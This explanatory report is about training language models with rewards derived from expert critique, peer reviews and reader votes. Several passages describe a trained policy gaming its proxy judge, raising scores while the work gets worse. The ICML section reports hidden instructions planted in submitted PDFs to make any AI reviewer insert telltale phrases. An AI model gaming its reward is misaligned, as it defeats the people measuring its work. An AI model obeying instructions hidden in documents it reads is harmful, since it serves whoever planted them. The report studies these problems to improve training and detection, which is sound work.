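# Professional Critique as a Reward Signal for Training AI Where No Mechanical Checker Exists

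## Rewards, checkers and professional critique

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, an outside check assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For language models, this works best where a program can compute the reward, such as a proof checker that accepts or rejects a proof, or a set of tests that a piece of code passes or fails. No program can do this for a short story or a research proposal, but editors, referees, jurors and critics judge such work professionally and have left a large written record of their verdicts. Researchers have begun to ask whether that record can be used to supply the reward.

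The lack of a mechanical checker already shows in what models can do. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, describe AI systems as superhuman on a range of checkable tasks but still rather weak at writing. They attribute this weakness to the reward, which they think fails to distinguish good prose from bad. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, a program cannot check most real-world tasks.

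In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei's ideal check is quick, runs on many outputs at once and ranks them by how good they are. It also requires that people agree on what a good answer is, and that the results closely match the answer's real quality. A language model can grade many short stories quickly and rank them, but it is doubtful whether people agree on what makes a story good, or whether the model's grades closely match real quality.

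### How training by reward works

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories. They gave it a topic of one to five words and asked for a story of 1,000 words. They trained the policy (the term for the model being trained) with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving models' reasoning.

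A round of GRPO starts with the policy writing several stories on the same topic, say four. A judge scores them out of 100, and they get 72, 64, 58 and 46. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean, is about 9.5. The algorithm computes for each story

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

which comes to +1.26, +0.42, −0.21 and −1.48. It then changes the policy's internal weights so that the word choices in the first two stories become a little more probable and those in the last two a little less, with the size of each push set by the advantage. Then the policy writes stories on another topic, and so on for hundreds or thousands of steps.

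Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too abruptly. The algorithm stops raising the probability of a word choice once it has risen by a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the story, and it limits decreases in the same way. The standard version also penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself, although many implementations omit this penalty.

If editors' opinions supply the scores, an editor who gives every story 20 points too many does no harm, because only differences within the group count. *RePO* (2025) points out that if all the stories get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. More awkwardly, dividing by the standard deviation makes scores of 61, 60, 60 and 59 push the policy exactly as hard as scores of 80, 60, 60 and 40. When the strong model that served as Ye and Benton's expert grader scored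 the same work again, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, so chance could easily determine the order of four stories of similar merit.

The score also covers the story as a whole, and the standard form of GRPO gives every word in an output the same advantage. If an editor thinks the opening is superb and the ending is a failure, a single score of 64 doesn't record the difference, and the algorithm pushes to make both passages more likely or both less likely.

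Training can require more scores than any panel of editors could provide. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step and ran 10,400 steps, for about 5.3 million scored answers. Training the story writer directly on its expert's scores needed on the order of 100,000 gradings. In practice, a program or another model has to do the scoring, and human judgment has to enter earlier, when someone builds the scorer.

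### Verifiers and reward models

For mathematics and code, the scorer is a verifier, which mechanically checks whether an output is right. DeepSeek-AI used verifiers to train a model called R1-Zero. The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The model also earned a reward for following the required format, and this stage of training used no worked solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

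Where no verifier exists, developers often train a reward model, which is a second model that reads an output and returns a score. It learns to do so from examples, most commonly pairwise preferences: labels saying which of two works someone judged better. Such labels contain no scores, and getting scores out of them is an old problem in statistics, the same one as rating sports teams from a list of match results. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each work a hidden score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a judge preferring one to the other. If stories A and B have scores a and b, then

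P(a judge prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose a reward model in training scores story A at 2 and story B at 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts that 73 editors out of 100 would pick A. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the editor's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the editor picked A and 1.31 if the editor picked B. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty over all the pairs. The gap widens where editors nearly always choose A and shrinks towards zero where they split evenly.

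GRPO, like a Bradley-Terry reward model, uses only the differences between scores, and *DeepSeekMath* gives this as a reason why GRPO and reward models suit each other. The combination has a drawback when editors disagree about which story is better. Bradley-Terry appropriately turns their disagreement into a small gap between scores. But if all the stories in a group have similar scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation widens the gaps, and the resulting advantages no longer reflect the editors' doubt.

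Bradley-Terry also gives each work a single score and treats all disagreement as noise around it. This is reasonable for tennis players, but less obviously right for a story that half the editors admire for its ornate prose and the other half reject for the same reason. The model would put such a story somewhere in the middle, where neither group would put it.

Developers now use verifiers and reward models side by side. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, was trained with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For tasks without a checkable answer, a judge compared each response with a fixed reference response, and the result was converted into a Bradley-Terry win rate that served as the reward. Any response with made-up citations received zero reward, which added a small mechanical check to the part of the system that otherwise depends on judgment.

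A reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands for the quality people want, but training can raise the score without improving that quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models built on preferences tend to favor superficial features such as length and formatting, and proposes scoring against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead.

Developers can also use expert work to train a model without any reward. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example inputs with the desired answers and train it to reproduce those answers. They could fine-tune the policy on prize-winning stories, or fine-tune a judge on past verdicts and reviews so that it produces similar ones for new work. DeepSeek-AI argues that this method limits the policy, because a model that learns to replicate human examples can't find anything better than them. With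 a reward, the policy might find something better, since it can try things that no one has written and keep whatever scores well. The limit matters less for a judge, because one that reproduced the verdicts of good editors would already be very useful.

### What counts as professional critique

The labels used to train a reward model can come from any source. DeepSeek-AI trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by another of the company's own models. Other developers pay annotators without special expertise, and Li and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on these annotators' rankings inherits the limits of their taste.

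Using a strong language model as the judge does not obviously solve the problem. Li and colleagues removed a section from each of a set of published papers, had leading models write a replacement, and asked leading models which version was better. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. This counts against the judges only if the originals were better. Li and colleagues assumed they were because they had selected high-quality papers, and at this stage they did not ask human readers. Still, a judge that regularly prefers a model's imitation to the work of capable professionals is a poor guide for a model meant to learn from them.

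Professional critique means judgments by people whose work includes judging. It takes several forms, which give a trainer different kinds of information. An editor's decision on a submitted story is a yes or no, and a juror's mark is a number. A prize yields pairwise preferences between the winner and every other story on the shortlist, but it doesn't rank the losers against each other. An edit gives two versions of the same passage, the later one presumably better, and shows where the fault lay. Only a written review gives reasons. The same forms exist for research proposals, where referees write reports, panels give marks and a funder says yes or no.

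Experiments can partly show how much the reasons help. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes earlier reward models for stories because they returned only a score or preference, with no explanation of why one story was better. Ye and Benton tested a closely related point by training one judge on their expert's full written assessments and another on the expert's numbers alone, with the same amount of data. The numbers-only judge was much easier for the policy to exploit.

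### The record and fresh feedback

Professional critique accumulates over the years, and some of it is public. Li and colleagues, for example, drew on reviewers' scores from the machine-learning conference ICLR, peer-review files published by the journal *Nature Communications*, and decision letters from *eLife*. In this report, "the record" means accumulated critique of this kind that developers use as training data. Its great advantage is that it already exists. Much of it also comes from people who had something at stake, such as a place in a journal or a prize to give away, which is rarely true of annotators comparing two chatbot answers.

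However, the record covers past human work, which differs from what the policy writes. In one of Ye and Benton's runs, the stories suddenly grew far too long and began to switch between languages. A magazine's archive would hold few verdicts on stories with these defects, because few writers submit them. The problem can get worse as training succeeds, since the policy keeps changing while the archive stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* notes that even in mathematics, an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It therefore also tests retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data.

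The alternative is fresh feedback, in which experts assess the policy's current outputs. Ye and Benton trained the policy against a cheap proxy judge, stopping at intervals to have the expert assess new outputs and to update the judge with those assessments. They tested this on short stories and 1,000-word plans for experiments in AI safety research. For stories, the version that worked well with the fewest expert assessments used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update. The policy achieved about 80% of the improvement produced by training directly on the expert's scores.

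In these experiments, a stronger language model stood in for the human expert. The results are therefore evidence about how many expert judgments such training needs, but not about human editors to any great extent, since editors get tired and hold quite different views of the same story. Even 3,000 stories is a lot of work for a small group of good editors. The record of old verdicts is attractive because, if a judge trained on it were already close to right, the editors would only have to correct the judge.

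### Agreement, quality and optimisation

Whether the record can serve as a verifier depends on three things that are easy to confuse. One is reliability, or how often independent experts agree about the same work. A second editor may reject the story that the first one accepted. If that happens about as often as chance would predict, a judge trained on the first editor's decisions will have learned little beyond that editor's habits. Averaging the verdicts of several editors reduces the effect of random disagreement, because their errors partly cancel.

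Validity is how closely the verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. Editors could agree perfectly and all be wrong, for example if they all favoured well-known names or the current style. Averaging their verdicts does not remove a shared error, and a judge trained on more of them only learns the error more thoroughly. Validity is also harder to test than agreement. A verdict on a research proposal can at least be compared with how the research turns out, but it is much less clear what a verdict on a short story could be compared with, apart from other people's later verdicts.

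These two correspond to the doubtful items on Wei's list. The remaining question is whether a judge built on expert verdicts stays reliable when a policy is trained to maximise its scores. A judge can predict editors' decisions very well on stories that people wrote in good faith and still misjudge other stories, and a policy that tries thousands of stories to raise its score will tend to find those errors. To limit this risk, DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training. The problem can occur even when the judge agrees fairly well with the expert. In some of the later rounds of Ye and Benton's story training, the proxy judge's scores still correlated positively with the expert's, but the stories got worse according to the expert.

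## Choosing and cleaning the record

A developer can train a judge on several kinds of past verdicts, but none of them directly measures how good a work is. An editor decides whether a paper deserves some of a journal's limited space, and a prize jury picks the best of that year's entries. The meaning of a verdict therefore depends on what the experts saw and what they had to decide.

| Record | What the expert saw | Question the expert answered | What is missing | What else moves the verdict |
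|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written review | The whole work, sometimes without the author's name | What are its strengths and faults? | Usually, reviews of rejected work | The reviewer's effort and expertise |
| Accept/reject decision | The reviews and at least part of the work | Should we publish this? | Usually, the rejected works themselves | Space, and the rival submissions |
| Journal tier | The paper, as sent to that journal | Is this good enough for us? | Earlier rejections elsewhere | Where the authors chose to send it |
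| Jury score or prize | The entries, or only a shortlist | Which of these is best? | Early losers, and usually the reasons | That year's competition, compromises among jurors |
| Expert edit | A draft | How can this passage be better? | A verdict on the whole work | House style, the editor's habits |
| Citation | The published paper and its authors' names | Is this relevant to what I am writing? | Unpublished work, and usually the reasons | The paper's age, field and fame |

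Edits can miss problems with a piece as a whole. An editor who repairs every sentence of a dull story leaves a record of many improvements and no sign that the story is dull. Citations apply to the whole paper, but scholars cite work to attack it as well as to build on it. Written reviews with scores and a final decision come closest to what a trainer needs, but Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) note in *Sem-Detect* that open peer-review data remain limited outside computer science.

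### The missing rejects

Most published collections of reviews cover only accepted work. *Nature Communications* publishes referee reports alongside the articles it accepts, and at some other publishers, including MDPI and PeerJ, authors can keep the reports private even after acceptance. A judge trained on these files sees plenty of criticism, but only of accepted papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, also releases reviews of accepted papers only. It received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Outsiders can't pair an accepted ICML paper with a rejected one, because the verdicts on the other 73% of submissions stay private.

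ICLR is the main exception. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 5,355 papers and rejected 8,408, and authors withdrew another 5,042. Under ICLR's current author guidelines, rejected papers stay public with their reviews, and withdrawn papers stay public too. A trainer should keep the withdrawn papers, because many authors presumably withdraw after reading discouraging reviews, and dropping their papers would remove much of the weakest work. The official acceptance rate, which counts every valid submission, was 27.4%, but the rate among papers that received a decision was 39%.

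Some of this material is also available in a tidier form in *SNOR v1* (2025), an open dataset of 38,262 submissions to ICLR (2017–2025) and NeurIPS (2021–2025). It includes 462,995 reviewer comments and links each paper to its citation count.

Even where rejected papers are available, some were rejected for reasons unrelated to quality. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because the author who had to review other papers in return for the submission had used AI to do so after agreeing not to. ICLR now allows each author at most 20 papers and plans to reject any excess at random. It is safest to leave out all "desk rejections", which organisers make for procedural reasons.

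Each verdict also has to be paired with the version of the paper that the reviewers read. ICLR authors can revise their papers during the discussion after the reviews, so the latest public version may already have fixed the faults that a reviewer complained about. Training on that version would teach the judge to complain about faults that aren't there. Duarte and colleagues avoided this problem by retrieving the reviewed version.

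ICLR's 2026 scores need to be handled separately from other years' scores. In November 2025 someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, and released the names of authors and reviewers for many submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR's organisers reset every score to its value before the authors had replied, and asked new area chairs (the people who oversee the reviewers) to infer how the discussion would have ended. The 2026 scores therefore record only first impressions, whereas in a normal year reviewers can raise their scores if the authors' reply convinces them.

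### From verdicts to matched pairs

Raw verdicts are hard to compare across years and fields. The usual remedy is to compare each work only with others that had similar chances, and to turn each comparison into a pairwise preference. Consider four invented papers:

| Paper | Field | Year | Pages | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer vision | 2019 | 30 | 400 |
| B | Learning theory | 2024 | 12 | 40 |
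| C | Computer vision | 2019 | 29 | 900 |
| D | Learning theory | 2024 | 12 | 15 |

If a trainer pairs paper A with paper B, A is preferred because it has 400 citations and B has 40, even though A has had five more years to collect them and, we can suppose, belongs to a field that produces far more citations. A judge trained on thousands of such pairs could score well by preferring long, old papers about computer vision, without learning anything about research quality.

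Matching on field, date and length pairs A with C and B with D. A loses to C and B beats D, which reverses the labels the naive method gave A and B. A trainer who still wanted to compare A with B could divide each paper's citations by those of its match. This gives 0.44 for A and 2.67 for B, which also reverses the original label, but it assumes that C and D are equally good papers, and nothing in the data supports that. Matched pairs don't need the assumption because they never compare A with B.

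The same procedure works for review scores and editorial decisions. A trainer can pair an accepted paper with a rejected one from the same conference, year and subfield, and skip pairs with nearly equal scores, since those decisions could easily have been due to chance.

Matching discards most of the possible pairs, and it can also discard information about quality. If longer stories tend to be better because their authors developed the idea further, then matching on length hides part of what the judge ought to learn. A trainer should match on features that affect the verdict but aren't part of a story's merit, and it is often unclear whether length is one of them.

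### LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of cleaning helps for short stories. Its data come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The votes are a crowd's opinion rather than professional critique, but the cleaning problems are much the same.

Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). They paired the remaining stories and dropped pairs whose upvote counts differed by less than 25%. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect upvotes, so they kept only pairs in which the story with more upvotes was posted later.

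The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs from stories posted before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories.

To test the filters, the researchers trained a small Bradley-Terry reward model, with about a billion parameters, on less carefully cleaned versions of the data. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model scored the winner higher, so guessing would get 50%. Without the timing rule or length balancing, accuracy levelled off at 65%, even with 395,000 training pairs, nine times as many as in the clean version. With the timing rule but no length balancing, training on 1.03 million pairs gave 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The fully cleaned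 data did better than either. The two rougher versions differ in more than one filter, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much each filter improves accuracy.

The test pairs went through the same cleaning as the training pairs, so a higher score means better agreement with the cleaned votes, but not necessarily a better sense of what makes a story good.

The best judge trained on the cleaned data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 78%. Fein and colleagues also prompted ready-made models to choose between the stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73%, GPT-4.1 reached 70%, and a Llama model the same size as the trained judge reached 58%. Training on the record made a small model better at this task than much larger ones, though the prompted models date from early 2025 and newer ones may well have closed the gap. Training a judge to write out its reasons before choosing made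 it worse, at 72%. It learned to do this from explanations GPT-4.1 wrote, not from anything the voters had said.

The trained judge did much worse on new material. The preprint of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and online workers compared the stories that the judge ranked best and worst. The workers chose the story it ranked best only 56% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should presumably be easy to tell apart, so the drop from 78% is a bad sign for anyone who wants to use the judge as a reward, though some of the drop may reflect disagreement among the workers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in the same test.

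Fein and colleagues also tested the judge on five public benchmarks built largely from machine-written text, some of which use professional writers' edits. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. Cleaning had made the readers' votes more consistent, but they still reflected readers' preferences rather than an editor's judgment. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. In a statistical analysis of the pairs, stories with long passages of world-building were less likely to win. Readers on another forum, or editors at a literary magazine, might prefer quite different things.

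### Reviews written by AI

A language model may have written any peer review dated from about 2023 onward, and matching cannot fix this problem. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on machine-written imitations, then ran it on samples from later years.

| Year | ICLR reviews classified as AI-written | *Nature Communications* reviews classified as AI-written |
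|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

All the imitations came from one model, and the 2025 figure for *Nature Communications* rests on 50 reviews out of 406. Still, the near-zero results for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the detector rarely mistakes human reviews for machine-written ones.

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) classified 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells AI detectors, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Duarte and colleagues compared Pangram's detector with their own on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference. Pangram's detector classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-written, 32% as human reviews polished by AI, and 44% as human. The figures from Duarte and colleagues'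 detector were 5%, 61% and 34%, respectively.

Both detectors found that AI had been used on most of the reviews, but their estimates of how often it had also supplied the opinion differ. A trainer cares about who supplied the opinion, because polishing an expert's sentences leaves the verdict intact. Neither estimate is very reliable. When Duarte and colleagues tested their detector on reviews of known origin, it misclassified 35% of purely human reviews as polished. It also missed about a third of AI-written reviews from models it had not been trained on, so its 5% estimate may well be too low.

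Rules against AI have helped only a little. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some willing reviewers either to a rule that banned AI or to one that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. Pangram's detector classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser rule. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. The conference had also hidden instructions in the submitted PDFs telling any AI to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. This caught 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban. The organisers deleted them, so the ICML record is already partly cleaned, but only of the most careless cases.

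AI involvement may also shift the scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that, in Pangram's analysis, scores averaged about 4.1 in human-written ICLR reviews and 4.4 in fully AI-written ones. The ICML experiment found almost no difference in scores between its two rules, but the two results are compatible. The looser rule raised AI involvement by only 13 percentage points, so even if AI added 0.3 to every score it influenced, the average would rise by about 0.04, which is smaller than the experiment's margin of error of 0.07. Pangram's gap could also have arisen because reviewers who hand their work to an AI are more lenient anyway.

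AI-written reviews are not necessarily worse than human ones. At the AAAI-26 conference, each of the 22,977 papers received a clearly labeled AI review, and in a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), authors and committee members preferred these to the human reviews on technical accuracy and some other criteria. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

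If this is right, it weakens the case for using the record at all, since the record is useful for opinions that don't come from a model, and a trainer can generate labeled AI reviews at any time. A judge that learns from unlabeled AI reviews picks up a model's preferences as if they were a human reviewer's, possibly including the preference for machine-written text that Li and colleagues found in leading models. AI reviews of the same paper also tend to make the same points. Duarte and colleagues measured how closely the claims in a review matched those in AI reviews of the same paper, and the typical similarity was 0.73 for other AI reviews and 0.64 for human ones, polished or not. Three AI reviews of one paper therefore provide less information than three independent opinions, and averaging them removes less error than a trainer would expect.

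The simplest protection against AI-written reviews is a cutoff date. Reviewers wrote the ICLR 2023 reviews in the autumn of 2022, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and Shen and Wang's detector flagged none of the 1,887 they sampled. But a cutoff excludes the years with the most reviews and leaves recent research out of the judge's training data. Filtering the later years with a detector keeps more data, provided the trainer removes only reviews that appear to be fully AI-written. Keeping only reviews that Duarte and colleagues' detector classifies as purely human would discard about a third of the real human reviews. The same detector misclassified fewer than 1% of human reviews as fully AI-written, so the milder filter loses few of them, although it will let some AI-generated opinions through.

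### Consent and licences

Public release lets anyone read a review, but it does not necessarily let a developer train on it, and most reviewers wrote for an editor and an author without expecting to teach a model. ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement, in which this reviewing service for computational linguistics asks authors and reviewers to donate their data under a licence. The donations can include drafts and the scores from before and after the authors' reply, which would solve the problem of matching text to verdict. Data on papers that were not accepted stay confidential for two years after submission. However, the collection contains only what people agree to give, and those who agree may not be typical.

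Reviewers' anonymity also needs protection. Linking reviews by the same person could help a trainer correct for harsh and generous reviewers, but it also makes reviewers easier to identify. They might object to that, given the threats that followed the OpenReview leak.

Copyright is a bigger problem for stories. The LitBench training data come from an existing dataset with a permissive licence, but its compilers could not license the stories themselves, because Reddit users keep the copyright in what they write. For the test set, Fein and colleagues released only post identifiers and code that fetches the text from Reddit. They had asked Reddit whether its terms allowed this but had received no answer when they submitted the paper.

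## Measuring how far experts agree

Once the verdicts are clean, a trainer needs to know how many would have been the same with different experts. The most direct test is to send the same work to two groups that don't know about each other. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done this twice.

In 2021 the organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and gave two copies of each paper to separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chair. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results for the 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews went out:

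| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The 580 include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77%. That sounds high, but both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed even if they had drawn lots. Kappa corrects for this:

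kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first committees accepted 23.4% of the papers and the second 22.1%. Two lotteries with these acceptance rates would both accept 5.2% of the papers and both reject 59.7%, so they would agree on 64.9%. The committees agreed on 77.0%, so kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or 0.345. Their agreement was thus about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Leaving out the withdrawn papers lowers kappa to 0.31.

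About half the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other, and a paper rejected by one had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. The first experiment, in 2014, was smaller but produced much the same result. Its committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, a kappa of 0.33 (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but consistency hardly changed.

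Many of the split decisions were borderline. Area chairs could mark a paper as one that might move up or down, and if such cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. Afterwards, the organisers showed some of the chairs the other committee's reviews. The chairs described the paper as borderline in 48% of the responses and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

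The committees agreed much less about the very best papers. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. This is discouraging for training on prizes, since a prize jury also has to pick a few works from among the best.

### Agreement on scores

For scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the works:

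intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + variance within works)

The variance within works is the spread of different reviewers' scores for the same work. If reviewers always agree on each work's score, the intraclass correlation is 1. If their scores for one work are no more alike than their scores for different works, it is 0.

Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the paper's merit as reviewers in general saw it, the reviewer's overall generosity, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The intraclass correlation for one reviewer is therefore 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46. Correcting for generosity removes the 0.24 and raises the correlation to 0.50, so half of the remaining variance still comes from the individual reviewer's opinion of the paper.

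An intraclass correlation below 0.4 is commonly considered low, and *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) uses the same threshold. Most studies of single reviewers report values below it. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 estimates from 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found a mean kappa of 0.17. Two referees who each recommend half the papers they read would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17.

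For scores, the mean reliability was 0.34 under a model that lets the true value vary between studies, and 0.23 under a model that assumes a single true value and so gives large studies more weight. (Of the 44 estimates behind these averages, 9 are squared correlations rather than intraclass correlations.) The lower figure may be closer to the truth. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies that found low agreement often went unpublished. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference.

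### Grant proposals

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree in their scores or written comments, and the estimated reliability was zero. They didn't even agree on what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses should produce.

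However, NIH had funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that a sample containing only winners will often produce an estimate of zero, even if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones across the full range. They found reliabilities above 0.6 for the full range of proposals reviewed by NIH and for the full range reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. If 0.6 were the reliability of three reviewers' average score, the reliability of a single reviewer would be about 0.33, close to the figure for journals.

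A larger NIH experiment falls between these results. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues used 412 scientists' assessments of 48 proposals, about 26 assessments per proposal, to estimate that the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 takes 12 reviewers. NIH funded all these proposals too, though half only after revision, so the range of quality was still fairly narrow.

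Reviewers in this experiment agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because publications and past grants are easy to count. As Forscher and colleagues point out, such a shortcut can be reliable without being valid. They also counted how often reviewers used nine categories of words, such as praise and negations, and estimated that raising the reliability of these counts to 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Individual reviewers used similar language across proposals, but reviewers of the same proposal did not use similar language. Word counts are a crude way to compare reviews, since two people can make the same criticism in different words. Even so, a judge trained on the wording of reviews could easily learn more about the reviewers than about the work.

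The largest recent study is *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), in which Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

When Hesselberg and colleagues corrected for harsh and generous reviewers by putting every reviewer's scores on a common scale, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer saw a particular application. A trainer may therefore gain little from linking reviews by the same person to make this correction, and linking them puts the reviewer's anonymity at risk.

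### Wine and collages

Wine judges don't do better. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested whether expert judges scored the same wine consistently. Between 2005 and 2008, each panel of four judges tasted a series of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples within the same medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges whose own scores change from one glass to the next can't match each other's scores very closely either.

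The evidence on creative work looks more encouraging. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the Consensual Assessment Technique, now widely used to measure creativity. Researchers ask people to make something, such as a collage or a short poem, under the same conditions. Experts in the field then independently rate the pieces relative to one another, in random order. The experts get no criteria and no training in how to rate, so they rely on their own sense of what is creative. These panels commonly reach reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9.

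These figures usually describe the average of a whole panel, while the low figures for referees usually describe one person. If ten judges together reach 0.80, the reliability of each judge is only about 0.29, similar to that of the Norwegian grant reviewers. With five judges it would be 0.44, which is higher than for referees at most journals, but not dramatically so.

### Why the results differ

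Panel size explains part of the gap, and the range of merit in the work explains another part. Collages by people with no special training probably vary widely in merit. Papers by professional scientists vary less, and grant proposals that have already won funding vary less still. In the NeurIPS figures, merit has a variance of 1.28 and the personal component has a variance of 1.27, so reliability is 0.50. If the standard deviation of merit were half as large, its variance would be 0.32 and reliability would fall to 0.20, even if the reviewers were just as careful.

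Two of the Norwegian funders show the same effect. Reviewers' scores differed from the application's average by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale at the Foundation Dam and by 1.00 at the Kavli Trust. Yet the reliability of one review was higher at Kavli, 0.26 against 0.18, because the scores there were spread about twice as widely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of EU research fellowships agree very closely, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers can again give similar scores without agreeing on which proposals are better.

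This matters for training because a policy's outputs also cover a narrow range. When GRPO compares four stories by the same model on the same topic, experts may agree much less about them than about a magazine's submissions.

Experts may also agree less as the stories improve. Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for the weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the best ones. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because if few applications are judged worth funding, even random verdicts would agree more often on rejections than on approvals. But the gap fits with the NeurIPS committees' trouble in choosing spotlights, and it suggests that training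 on expert verdicts can teach a model to avoid bad work more easily than to produce excellent work.

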